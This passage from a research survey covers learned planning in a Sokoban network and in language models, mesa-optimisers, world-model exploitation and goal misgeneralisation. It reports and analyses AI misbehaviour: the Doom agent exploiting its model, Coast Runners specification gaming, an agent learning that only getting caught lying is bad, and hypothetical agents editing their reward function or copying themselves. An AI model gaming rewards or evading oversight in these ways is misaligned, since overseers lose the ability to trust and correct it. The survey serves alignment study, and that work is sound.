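The probes showed that the network had a plan but not how it made one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a trained DRC. The network has 96 channels across its three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers labelled 59 of these "path channels". In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will later push a box right from that square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover moves up to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the agent has made the first.

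To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the long-term memory in a group of channels, so that the channels still worked but carried only what the network could compute from the previous observation. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

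They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own movement, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits based on probes had worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked almost every time, but this is weak evidence of planning, since a network without a plan must also represent its next move somewhere.

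Suppose a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network first marks short pieces of path at the box, the target and the agent. In each round of computation, small sets of weights extend every piece to the next square in the same direction, and weaker sets let it turn. The pieces grow from both ends until they meet. These weights act as a small world model because they mark the square a push would lead to and stop extending the path at obstacles.

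On the box's square, "down" and "right" now both have high numbers. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a small advantage soon becomes a large one. This network's weights slightly favour "down", so the route that starts with "down" stays active and the other fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

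The network drops bad routes in a similar way. A wall produces a negative number, and the weights that extend a path also carry that number back along it. The path weakens as far as the last junction, where another direction can take over. In one large level, the researchers changed the negative numbers near a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a path from weakening in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier examples that the network evaluates routes, because it identifies the signal that makes the network drop a route and shows what happens without that signal.

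The numbers in the path channels therefore work somewhat like a value function, since they determine which route the network keeps. Other parts of the algorithm are very different from MuZero's tree search, because the DRC never represents a whole future board and handles each box separately.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main mechanisms. The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. In levels much larger than those used in training, the original network failed because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level on grids up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. This repair is good evidence that the explanation is right. The explanation is still incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels and don't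 know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

The DRC's design also helped it. Its memory has the same layout as the puzzle, and information spreads between neighbouring squares, which suits route-finding. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with one that had no spatial layout, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different type and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they say nobody knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

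### Chess and language models

Erik Jenner and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead. They found evidence inside the network that later moves in a line of play affect its choice of the next move. But as Bush and colleagues point out, Jenner's team didn't investigate whether the network could plan in the fuller sense.

Planning is harder to study in language models because their possible goals are less clear than getting a box onto a target. Researchers have mostly used rhyme. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could write most of a line and look for a rhyme only at the end, which is roughly what researchers at Anthropic expected Claude to do. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a representation of "rabbit"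 inside the model that was active before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then inserted a representation of either "rabbit" or "green" into the model as it wrote 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning of this kind. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning). The representation of "rabbit" met both conditions, because suppressing it changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

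One study tested Qwen-3, a family of open models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it must represent the noun one word early. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always wrote the more common "a". Switching off the representation of the noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening it in models that had failed often corrected their mistake.

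Longer plans were rare. Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets to complete. Near the end of the second line, the larger models used the end of the first to retrieve the rhyming sound. Changing that sound in advance made the 14-billion-parameter model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words the model would have written without the change. The models thus showed forward planning, since they represented the rhyme before producing it, but little backward planning, which would mean choosing the earlier words to fit the rhyme.

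In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to planning, based on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. When they changed the internal state at a single token near the end of the first line, the models switched to a different rhyme. The rest of the wording often changed too. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the edit it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words already favoured that rhyme. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

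Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers make the edit. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing its representation is a little like changing the prompt. Even a model that ignores the rhyme until the last moment would respond to that edit. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore compared edits at that word with edits at the line break after it. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. Editing the representation there changed Gemma's rhyme up to 63% of the time but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

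This weakens the case that most open models store a plan at the line break, but they could still use the first line's last word to prepare for a rhyme while writing the second line. The second test by Maar and colleagues suggests that they do so to some extent. None of the three 2026 studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning encourages planning more than ordinary text prediction does. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas in text prediction the training text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". Leading models can also write out a plan before they act, which doesn't require a hidden plan.

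### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that runs a search towards an objective of its own. Developers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the network's own objective. If the two differ, a network that searches well could become very effective at achieving something its developers didn't intend.

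Taufeeque and colleagues say the DRC proves that mesa-optimisers exist among agents. It has an internal search, and its learned values differ slightly from its reward function. The reward function takes off 0.1 for every step, so a shorter solution earns more, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The researchers showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares instead of two, it chose the shorter. The network picks whichever route connects first. In normal play, all routes start growing at the same time, so the first to connect is usually the shortest and the difference does no harm.

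These results confirm part of Hubinger's worry. Ordinary model-free training can produce a search that nobody designed, and the values guiding that search need not match the reward function exactly. The results don't show a network searching for something its designers would object to. The DRC still plans routes that put boxes on targets, and the known mismatch affects only which route it takes. Its plans cover about 50 steps in a small puzzle, and researchers have not found anything inside it that represents people or its own training. Whether a more capable network would pursue a seriously different goal is a question about goal misgeneralisation, which can also happen without internal search. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether today's language-model agents internally optimise a goal at all.

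### A hidden planner inside an agent that already has one

The DRC had no built-in planner, so learning to search improved its results. An agent like MuZero already has one, so there may be less reason for a second to develop. Byrnes thinks the central danger in such an agent is that its world model, planner and value function will work as designed and produce a plan to kill people. He considers this problem unsolved, and regards a second planner hidden inside the world model as a more exotic worry.

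He gives two reasons for thinking a hidden planner is unlikely. First, programmers who build a world model will probably design its training to search among plausible descriptions of the world, rather than among all possible computer programs, some of which contain complete agents. Second, a hidden agent would have to rebuild the planning and value-learning machinery that the programmers had already supplied. He thinks a hidden planner would be easy to deal with if one did appear.

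A reader of Byrnes's work suggested that a hidden planner could be smarter than the value function and devise harmful plans that still score well. After Byrnes answered, the reader proposed a more gradual route to a similar result. A simple value function may be bad at judging unfamiliar, abstract plans, but the world model could predict how well a plan would serve what it represents as the agent's goals. If those predictions usually turned out well, the value function might learn to rely on them. Most of the optimisation would then happen in the world model, towards goals stored there as beliefs.

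Byrnes replied that the world model predicts what will happen, while the value function determines whether that is desirable. Rewards keep correcting the value function, so it can't keep rating plans highly if they don't lead to the expected reward. A goal with no connection to reward, such as increasing the share of shirts with an odd number of buttons, would never motivate the agent. The reader accepted some of this but still argued that the hardest long-range planning would depend on the world model's estimates.

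Byrnes's reply is most convincing for an agent that keeps learning while it acts. Dreamer 4 finishes training before it plays Minecraft, so no new reward would correct its value function during the game. Even with continual learning, a correction could come too late if the first bad plan did irreversible damage. The Sokoban results can't settle the disagreement, because the DRC has no separate world model in which a second planner could form. A direct test would be to look for the same signs of search, such as paths that grow, compete and fade, inside the world model of an agent that already has a planner.

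## What happens when a planner exploits errors in its world model?

A planner that works as designed can still choose a bad plan if its world model is wrong. It picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it is more likely to choose plans whose return the model overestimates, and a longer search is more likely to find them. Researchers call this model exploitation. In a 2018 case, an agent learned movements that put out fireballs in its world model but not in the real game. MuZero's model also makes large errors on unusual moves, although its policy mostly keeps the search away from those moves. The available remedies reduce the problem, but most also make it harder for an agent to find plans better than the ones it already knows.

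### The optimiser's curse

Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the model's estimate for each plan has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

| Number of plans compared | Average predicted value of the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
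| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimiser's curse. It comes entirely from choosing the highest of many imperfect estimates, because the model here has no bias towards optimism.

A longer search can still be worthwhile if some plans are truly better than others. Suppose the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 100 plans then appears to be worth 3.5 but is actually worth 1.8. With 1,000 plans, it appears to be worth 4.6 but is actually worth 2.3. Searching more finds a better plan, but it also widens the gap between the plan's predicted and true values.

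Searching more plans can make the result worse when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose the planner has one familiar plan, which it correctly values at 1. It also considers unfamiliar plans that are all worth −1, but its estimates of their values have the same random errors as before. If there are 10 unfamiliar plans, the chance that at least one looks better than the familiar plan is 21%. With 100 it is 90%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%.

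Learned models tend to have this weakness because they are least accurate about situations missing from their training data. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for self-driving cars. A planner that considers only the actions in its recordings can hardly drive better than the recorded drivers. If it considers other actions, it tends to choose the ones the model overrates.

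### How errors grow over a rollout

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and a rollout never recovers from an error. After 16 steps, the length that Dreamer 3 uses, 85% of rollouts are still correct, compared with 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a limit on how far such errors can lower an agent's return:

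true return ≥ predicted return − [ 2γR(m + 2p) / (1 − γ)² + 4Rp / (1 − γ) ]

R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The model's error, m, is the largest difference between the model's and the real environment's probabilities for any set of outcomes, averaged over the states in which the agent gathered its data. The term p measures, in the same way, how much the new policy differs from the one that gathered the data. This difference adds to the model's error because a new policy can reach states that the model was not trained on.

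If R = 1, m = 0.01 and p = 0, then at γ = 0.9 the bound allows the true return to be up to 1.8 lower than predicted, when the highest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, it allows a gap of 198, but the highest possible return is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Making the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), ten times longer makes the bound on the error about 100 times larger.

This is a worst case, and real models often do better. Janner and colleagues' model of a simulated one-legged hopper was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, although shorter rollouts trained better policies. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

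A planner doesn't need exact predictions if its model still ranks policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a correct ranking is almost as hard to guarantee as exact predictions. If an agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, its model either ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or reverses the order of some pair. The only exceptions are when every policy is equally good in the model or in the environment. The result holds even among policies that are all close to the best, so good training doesn't avoid the problem.

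Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The same work therefore calculates a safe horizon, within which the model and the environment can't both favour opposite policies by more than a tolerance ε:

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the model's largest error for any state and action. With ε = 1, a model with an error of 0.01 is safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. To reach 101 steps, the error has to be 0.0001. Planning about nine times further requires a model 100 times more accurate, at least in the worst case.

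### The agent that put out fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room in a scenario from the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train a world model that predicts the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the world model.

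In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. The controller's input included the world model's internal memory, so it could more easily learn which movements changed that memory in useful ways. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal workings.

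They made such tricks harder by using a setting called temperature to add randomness to the model's predictions. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

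The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had almost perfect scores in the model, but in the real game they did no better than a player that moves at random, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need a trick to score well in the model, because the monsters there never fired whatever it did. At 1.15, the added randomness made the model harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At higher temperatures, the model became too hard to learn from.

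The scores in the model were a poor guide to which controller to use, since the controller that scored highest there did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game. Testing was cheap and safe for Doom, but it wouldn't be for a car or a power station.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

The Doom model learned only from random play, whereas MuZero keeps training its model on its own latest games, which should help the model stay accurate where accuracy matters. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far this works. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence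 would actually earn.

MuZero's predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate over short horizons, but the error grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to ten steps, or five in Breakout. Its models were therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that had gathered their training data.

He and colleagues also had the models evaluate every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This held in all three games and at different stages of training.

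Model errors can also keep a planner from finding good plans. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training gave very inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model underestimates the value of a strong policy, searching deeper in that model won't help the agent find it.

To see how well MuZero's learned models support planning, He and colleagues replaced the value function at the end of each simulated path in its search with random rollouts in the model. In some tests they also removed the learned policy that suggests moves and gave every action equal probability, which left the search free to go anywhere. Without the policy, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than with the game's real rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

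When the learned policy guided the search, planning in the model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than planning with the real rules did. In Breakout, planning in the model never beat the policy alone. MuZero's designers included the policy to save time by narrowing the search, but He et al. found that it also keeps the search on moves whose results the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, the model made smaller prediction errors on the paths explored by a guided search than on those explored by an unguided one.

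These were small games without randomness, and MuZero doesn't normally plan without its value function. In Go, search with MuZero's model did about as well as search with the real rules, though the policy guided that search too. The results suggest that MuZero avoids serious model exploitation partly because its search rarely explores plans very different from what it already does.

### Accurate models that plan badly

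Checking that a model predicts well before using it may not prevent these failures. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model can be more accurate overall and still be worse for choosing actions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call this gap between predicting well and earning reward "objective mismatch" and look for it in trained models.

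Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and used each with a planner much like TD-MPC2's. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that were more accurate on recordings of expert control, but reward had no clear relationship to accuracy on data from across the whole range of possible states.

They also tried to damage a good Cart Pole model without making its predictions less accurate. They adjusted only its last layer, which has about 1% of its parameters, and looked for changes that reduced the planner's reward. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score for predicting held-out data rose slightly. The planner's action sequences looked much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the model had a large effect on the outcome.

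The researchers searched for a bad model on purpose, so their result shows that a model with a good prediction score can still be bad, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Zholus and colleagues found that RoboJEPA models with lower prediction error also planned better, but this trend across many models doesn't guarantee that a particular plan will work.

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to prediction errors near the best path through a task. This helped when training data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Models that learned only from states very close to that path did worse, because small disturbances pushed the agent into states they hadn't learned.

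### Remedies and their costs

One common remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. Janner and colleagues picked one of their models at random for each step of a rollout, so that a policy couldn't rely on the mistakes of any single model. Averaging the models' estimates also weakens the optimiser's curse if their errors are independent. In the example with 1,000 worthless plans, averaging five models would reduce the apparent value of the best one from 3.2 to 1.4. Averaging wouldn't help if all five made the same errors, and models trained on the same recordings are likely to share some errors because they lack the same experience. Training five models also takes about five times as much computation as training one.

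The amount of uncertainty can also count against a plan. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a method for agents that learn from fixed recordings and so can't correct their model by trying things out. It trains the policy on a reduced reward:

penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the model's estimated uncertainty, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Each model in an ensemble predicts a range of outcomes, and u is the widest of these ranges. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 6. With λ = 1, the penalized rewards are 4 and 3, so the agent takes the familiar action. Lowering λ to 0.5 changes them to 4.5 and 6, so the agent takes the unfamiliar one.

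Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the agent will do at least as well as any other policy, minus 2λ times the total uncertainty along that policy's path. So it should do about as well as the policy that made the recordings, for which the uncertainty is small. In practice nobody knows the model's true error, and the spread that MOPO uses for u is not guaranteed to be at least that large.

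An agent trained with the penalty can still go beyond its data. In one test, the recordings showed a half-cheetah learning to run, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, and the scores were 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later adapted the method to train policies for real robots.

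Caution can also reduce performance. When trained on recordings that mixed expert runs of the hopper with weaker ones, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The same method without the penalty scored 56.0, and an agent that imitated the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when it learns from expert data.

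Shorter rollouts leave less time for errors to build up. Janner and colleagues started each rollout from a real, recorded state and ran the model for only a few steps. An early version of their theory, taken literally, implied that the agent should not use the model at all. They then found that the model was more accurate under new policies than the theory had assumed, which justified short rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, their agent needed 300,000 real steps to reach a level that a leading model-free method reached after 3 million. Even single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit.

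With short rollouts, the hopper's predicted returns closely matched its real ones, so there was little sign of model exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similarly small gap for a planner that looks a short way ahead and replans after every action, but measures it on only one simulated task. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead adapts the length of each rollout to how certain the model is. Shorter rollouts make the agent depend more on its value function being right.

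Dreamer 4's penalty for moving away from human players' behaviour also limits exploitation of the model's errors. Unlike MOPO's penalty, it doesn't depend on how certain the model is, so it discourages a good strategy that no player used, even if the model predicts the results correctly. Hafner and colleagues gave the penalty less weight than the terms that reward success, so the policy can still improve on the players. They also added a little noise to the past frames that the model predicts from, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own predictions.

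New experience can correct errors in the world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, and describes a system that uses the new policy's experience to update the model. But the agent has to make mistakes before it can learn from them, which is unacceptable on a public road.

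Qu and colleagues' driving system, SAFER, learns from mistakes staged in simulation, which come from partly trained drivers and scripted errors such as braking too late. At every step, an expert driving program records what it would have done and how good the situation is. The model therefore learns the consequences of bad driving before the planner has to choose between manoeuvres. Every tenth of a second, the planner compares 135 possible manoeuvres over the next 1.6 seconds and penalises each for its predicted risk of a collision. SAFER also keeps updating its model from its own driving.

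In the CARLA driving simulator, SAFER completed 95% of its routes on average, more than any competing method. This suggests that wider training data can reduce the need for caution. But the approach requires an expert that can judge any situation and an environment where the system can fail safely. In the CARLA tests, the system also had an exact overhead view of the traffic, which a real car doesn't have.

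*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can also cause model errors by manipulating data or observations.

### When people can't judge the plan

Ha and Schmidhuber could recognise the fireball trick at once because they knew how the game worked. They could also test each controller in the real game with little effort or risk. People may have neither advantage when they check the plans of a system that knows more than they do about, say, chemistry or financial markets.

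A surprising plan with a high predicted value could be a real discovery or the result of a model error. Inspecting the rollout may not show which, because the same model generated it. People who review plans using their own judgement are also subject to the optimiser's curse. If a planner produces 1,000 proposals and reviewers approve the one that looks best, they are likely to pick one whose flaws they have missed. The risk is greater if the planner searches for plans that reviewers will approve.

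A second world model could check the first. Wang and colleagues point out that the check is only as reliable as the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates. Two models trained on the same data could approve the same bad plan. Reviewers may also find it hard to tell whether the agent's world model or its reward function is at fault. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a faulty world model leads an agent to prefer the worse of two policies, some faulty reward function would produce the same preference in an agent with a correct world model.

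Greater capability also works against model exploitation. A plan that depends on a model error fails to earn the predicted reward, so the agent itself benefits from finding and correcting such errors. A more capable agent should have a more accurate model and be better at recognising when to gather more information. Model exploitation differs in this way from a flaw in the agent's goals, which better predictions wouldn't remove.

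The problem will shrink overall only if models improve faster than planners lengthen their horizons and compare more plans. A longer horizon requires much greater accuracy, and comparing more plans gives a planner more chances to find one that the model overrates. Small trials would catch many of the remaining errors before they did much harm, but not those that appear only at full scale, when the damage may be irreversible.

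## How can an agent's learned values differ from what its designers wanted?

An agent can predict accurately, plan well and still do something its designers would hate, because its value function rates the wrong plans highly. According to Byrnes, this can happen because the reward function doesn't match the designers' intentions, or because the value function the agent learns doesn't match the reward function. Experiments with games show that learned values can go wrong even when the reward function is right. An agent rewarded for collecting coins learned to run to the right instead, and superhuman Go programs lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to more capable agents, and about whether the mostly good behaviour of language models is a reason for optimism.

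### Two gaps between intentions and values

Byrnes set out this argument in *My AGI Threat Model* and has since updated it in *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026). The reward function differs from what the designers intended because programmers have to write it as code, which a computer follows literally. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent accumulated points by spinning in circles while on fire, although its designers wanted it to follow the course. Researchers call this specification gaming, or outer misalignment.

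Rewards that help an agent learn can move its values further from what its designers wanted. Designers may reward curiosity, for example, so that the agent explores. Byrnes imagines an agent so curious about the digits of π that it covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He thinks programmers could probably switch this reward off once the agent was intelligent enough, but they might have to find the right moment by trial and error.

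Inner misalignment, the gap between the reward function and the value function, arises partly because the two take different inputs. Programmers can connect the reward function to anything, such as a button or the results of a test. In Byrnes's design, the value function takes the latent state of the world model as input, so it evaluates everything in terms of concepts the agent has learned. For example, a person can't like football before learning what it is. People can also dislike the idea of an infinite universe, although their innate rewards don't respond to it.

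The value function may have to score ideas unlike anything the reward function has ever scored, such as founding a company or copying the agent's software to another computer. Byrnes points out that new ideas are the main benefit of intelligence, and the value function is also most likely to be wrong about them.

### How the value function goes wrong

One cause is that several different values can fit the same rewards. Suppose the designers give the agent a negative reward each time they catch it lying. If they catch every lie, "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" fit the agent's experience equally well. Once the agent lies without being caught, "getting caught lying is bad" fits better, so further training may make the problem worse. Byrnes now argues that any reward based only on an agent's visible behaviour will eventually produce a badly misaligned agent, though he calls this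 a bold claim.

The agent can also credit the wrong thing for a reward. Learning raises or lowers the value of whatever the agent believes caused the reward. If a man mistakes Tessa for her identical twin Jessa, and Tessa punches him, he will become nervous around Jessa. Human superstitions arise in a similar way.

A single reward function can also produce conflicting desires. Someone who likes candy but wants to be healthy may throw all their candy away when they aren't hungry, so that they act on the desire for health from then on. Similarly, designers who want an agent to balance two goals might get one that pursues only a single goal, without being able to predict which.

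Finally, the agent's concepts can change. An agent that wants to do what its programmer wants may start by assuming that the programmer's wishes are consistent. Later it learns that a person's wishes can contradict each other and depend on the situation. Its old goal then no longer has a clear meaning, and its past rewards may not determine what the new goal should be. Byrnes warns that this could happen after years of good behaviour. For example, an agent might read a philosophy book, decide that everything is conscious, and stop valuing people more than ants.

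Most of these examples are about people or imagined agents. They make the causes plausible but don't show how often each would affect a real system.

### When a value function is correct

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that the value function was bound to be misaligned because it would differ from the reward function. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that the two are supposed to differ. If an agent earns reward for being high up, the top of a slide gives a high reward but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Demski said that a value function is aligned with a reward function when it solves the Bellman equation for that reward function and the world model. Byrnes agreed, and he now defines an aligned value function as one that reflects the reward a plan would actually bring.

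By this standard, a difference in inputs doesn't make a value function wrong. But if the latent state leaves out something that affects future rewards, no value function based on it can be right everywhere. A value function can also satisfy the equation in every situation the agent has met but fail in a new one. Demski therefore suggested that good predictions on average aren't enough, and that the chance of a catastrophically bad prediction should be very low.

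As Demski pointed out, a planner that simulated a plan to its end could add up the rewards, if it could predict them. It would then rely less on its value function and more on its world model.

### The agent that ignored the coin

The best-known evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the dangers but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In this example of goal misgeneralisation, the reward function was exactly what the designers wanted, but during training, running right had earned the same reward as going for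 the coin.

The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal rather than just as a means of opening chests.

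The CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 images from different parts of the levels. The output was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The value function's output was highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight through all 114 times. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but its value function had learned to value the wall and its policy had learned to move right. A planner using the same value function would probably have stopped at the wall, so the goal an agent pursues can depend on which of its parts chooses the action.

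In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Asking always improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Their analysis suggests that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. This supports Byrnes's point about concepts, because an agent can't value something it doesn't represent.

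These agents had no world model, and a world model might help. Dreamer's has to reconstruct the image, so its training favors representing the coin. A value-equivalent model like MuZero's could leave the coin out as long as the wall predicted the reward equally well. But even a perfect representation of the coin doesn't determine whether the agent will value the coin or the wall.

*AnyGoal* (2026) measures whether a world model still predicts well when a new goal combines familiar states and actions in new ways. This was difficult for a range of models. The result weakens the hope that designers can change an agent's goal and keep its world model unchanged, though it doesn't show what an agent would value, because the failures were in prediction. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planners that propose their own targets. It argues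 that an estimator that rejects unreachable targets reduces goal misgeneralisation as well as incompetence. Such an estimator would still accept reachable targets that the designers would object to.

### Preventing goal misgeneralisation

Varying the coin's position during training fixes much of the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere.

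Another approach changes what training optimises. Suppose that in one level in 1,000, the coin is away from the agent's usual route. An agent that always runs right loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. But its regret, the difference between its return and the best possible return, is large in that level, so training to minimise the worst regret would concentrate there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the policy the theory predicts.

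Both approaches need training levels that separate the intended goal from the alternatives. Designers can easily make such levels when they already know the agent may confuse a coin with a wall. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* adds that programmers can choose an agent's early training environment, but an agent that keeps learning will also learn from the real world, which they can't control.

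Continual learning also helps reduce goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that researchers who study language models often overestimate the problem because they assume that training ends before deployment. If the CoinRun agent kept learning, it would find that running to an empty wall earned nothing, and its values could change. He thinks the problem remains in two situations. The first is when an agent takes an irreversible action, such as permanently editing its own reward function, because later learning comes too late to correct it. The second is when an agent deliberately avoids an experience that would change its values, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

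### How Go programs lose to weak opponents

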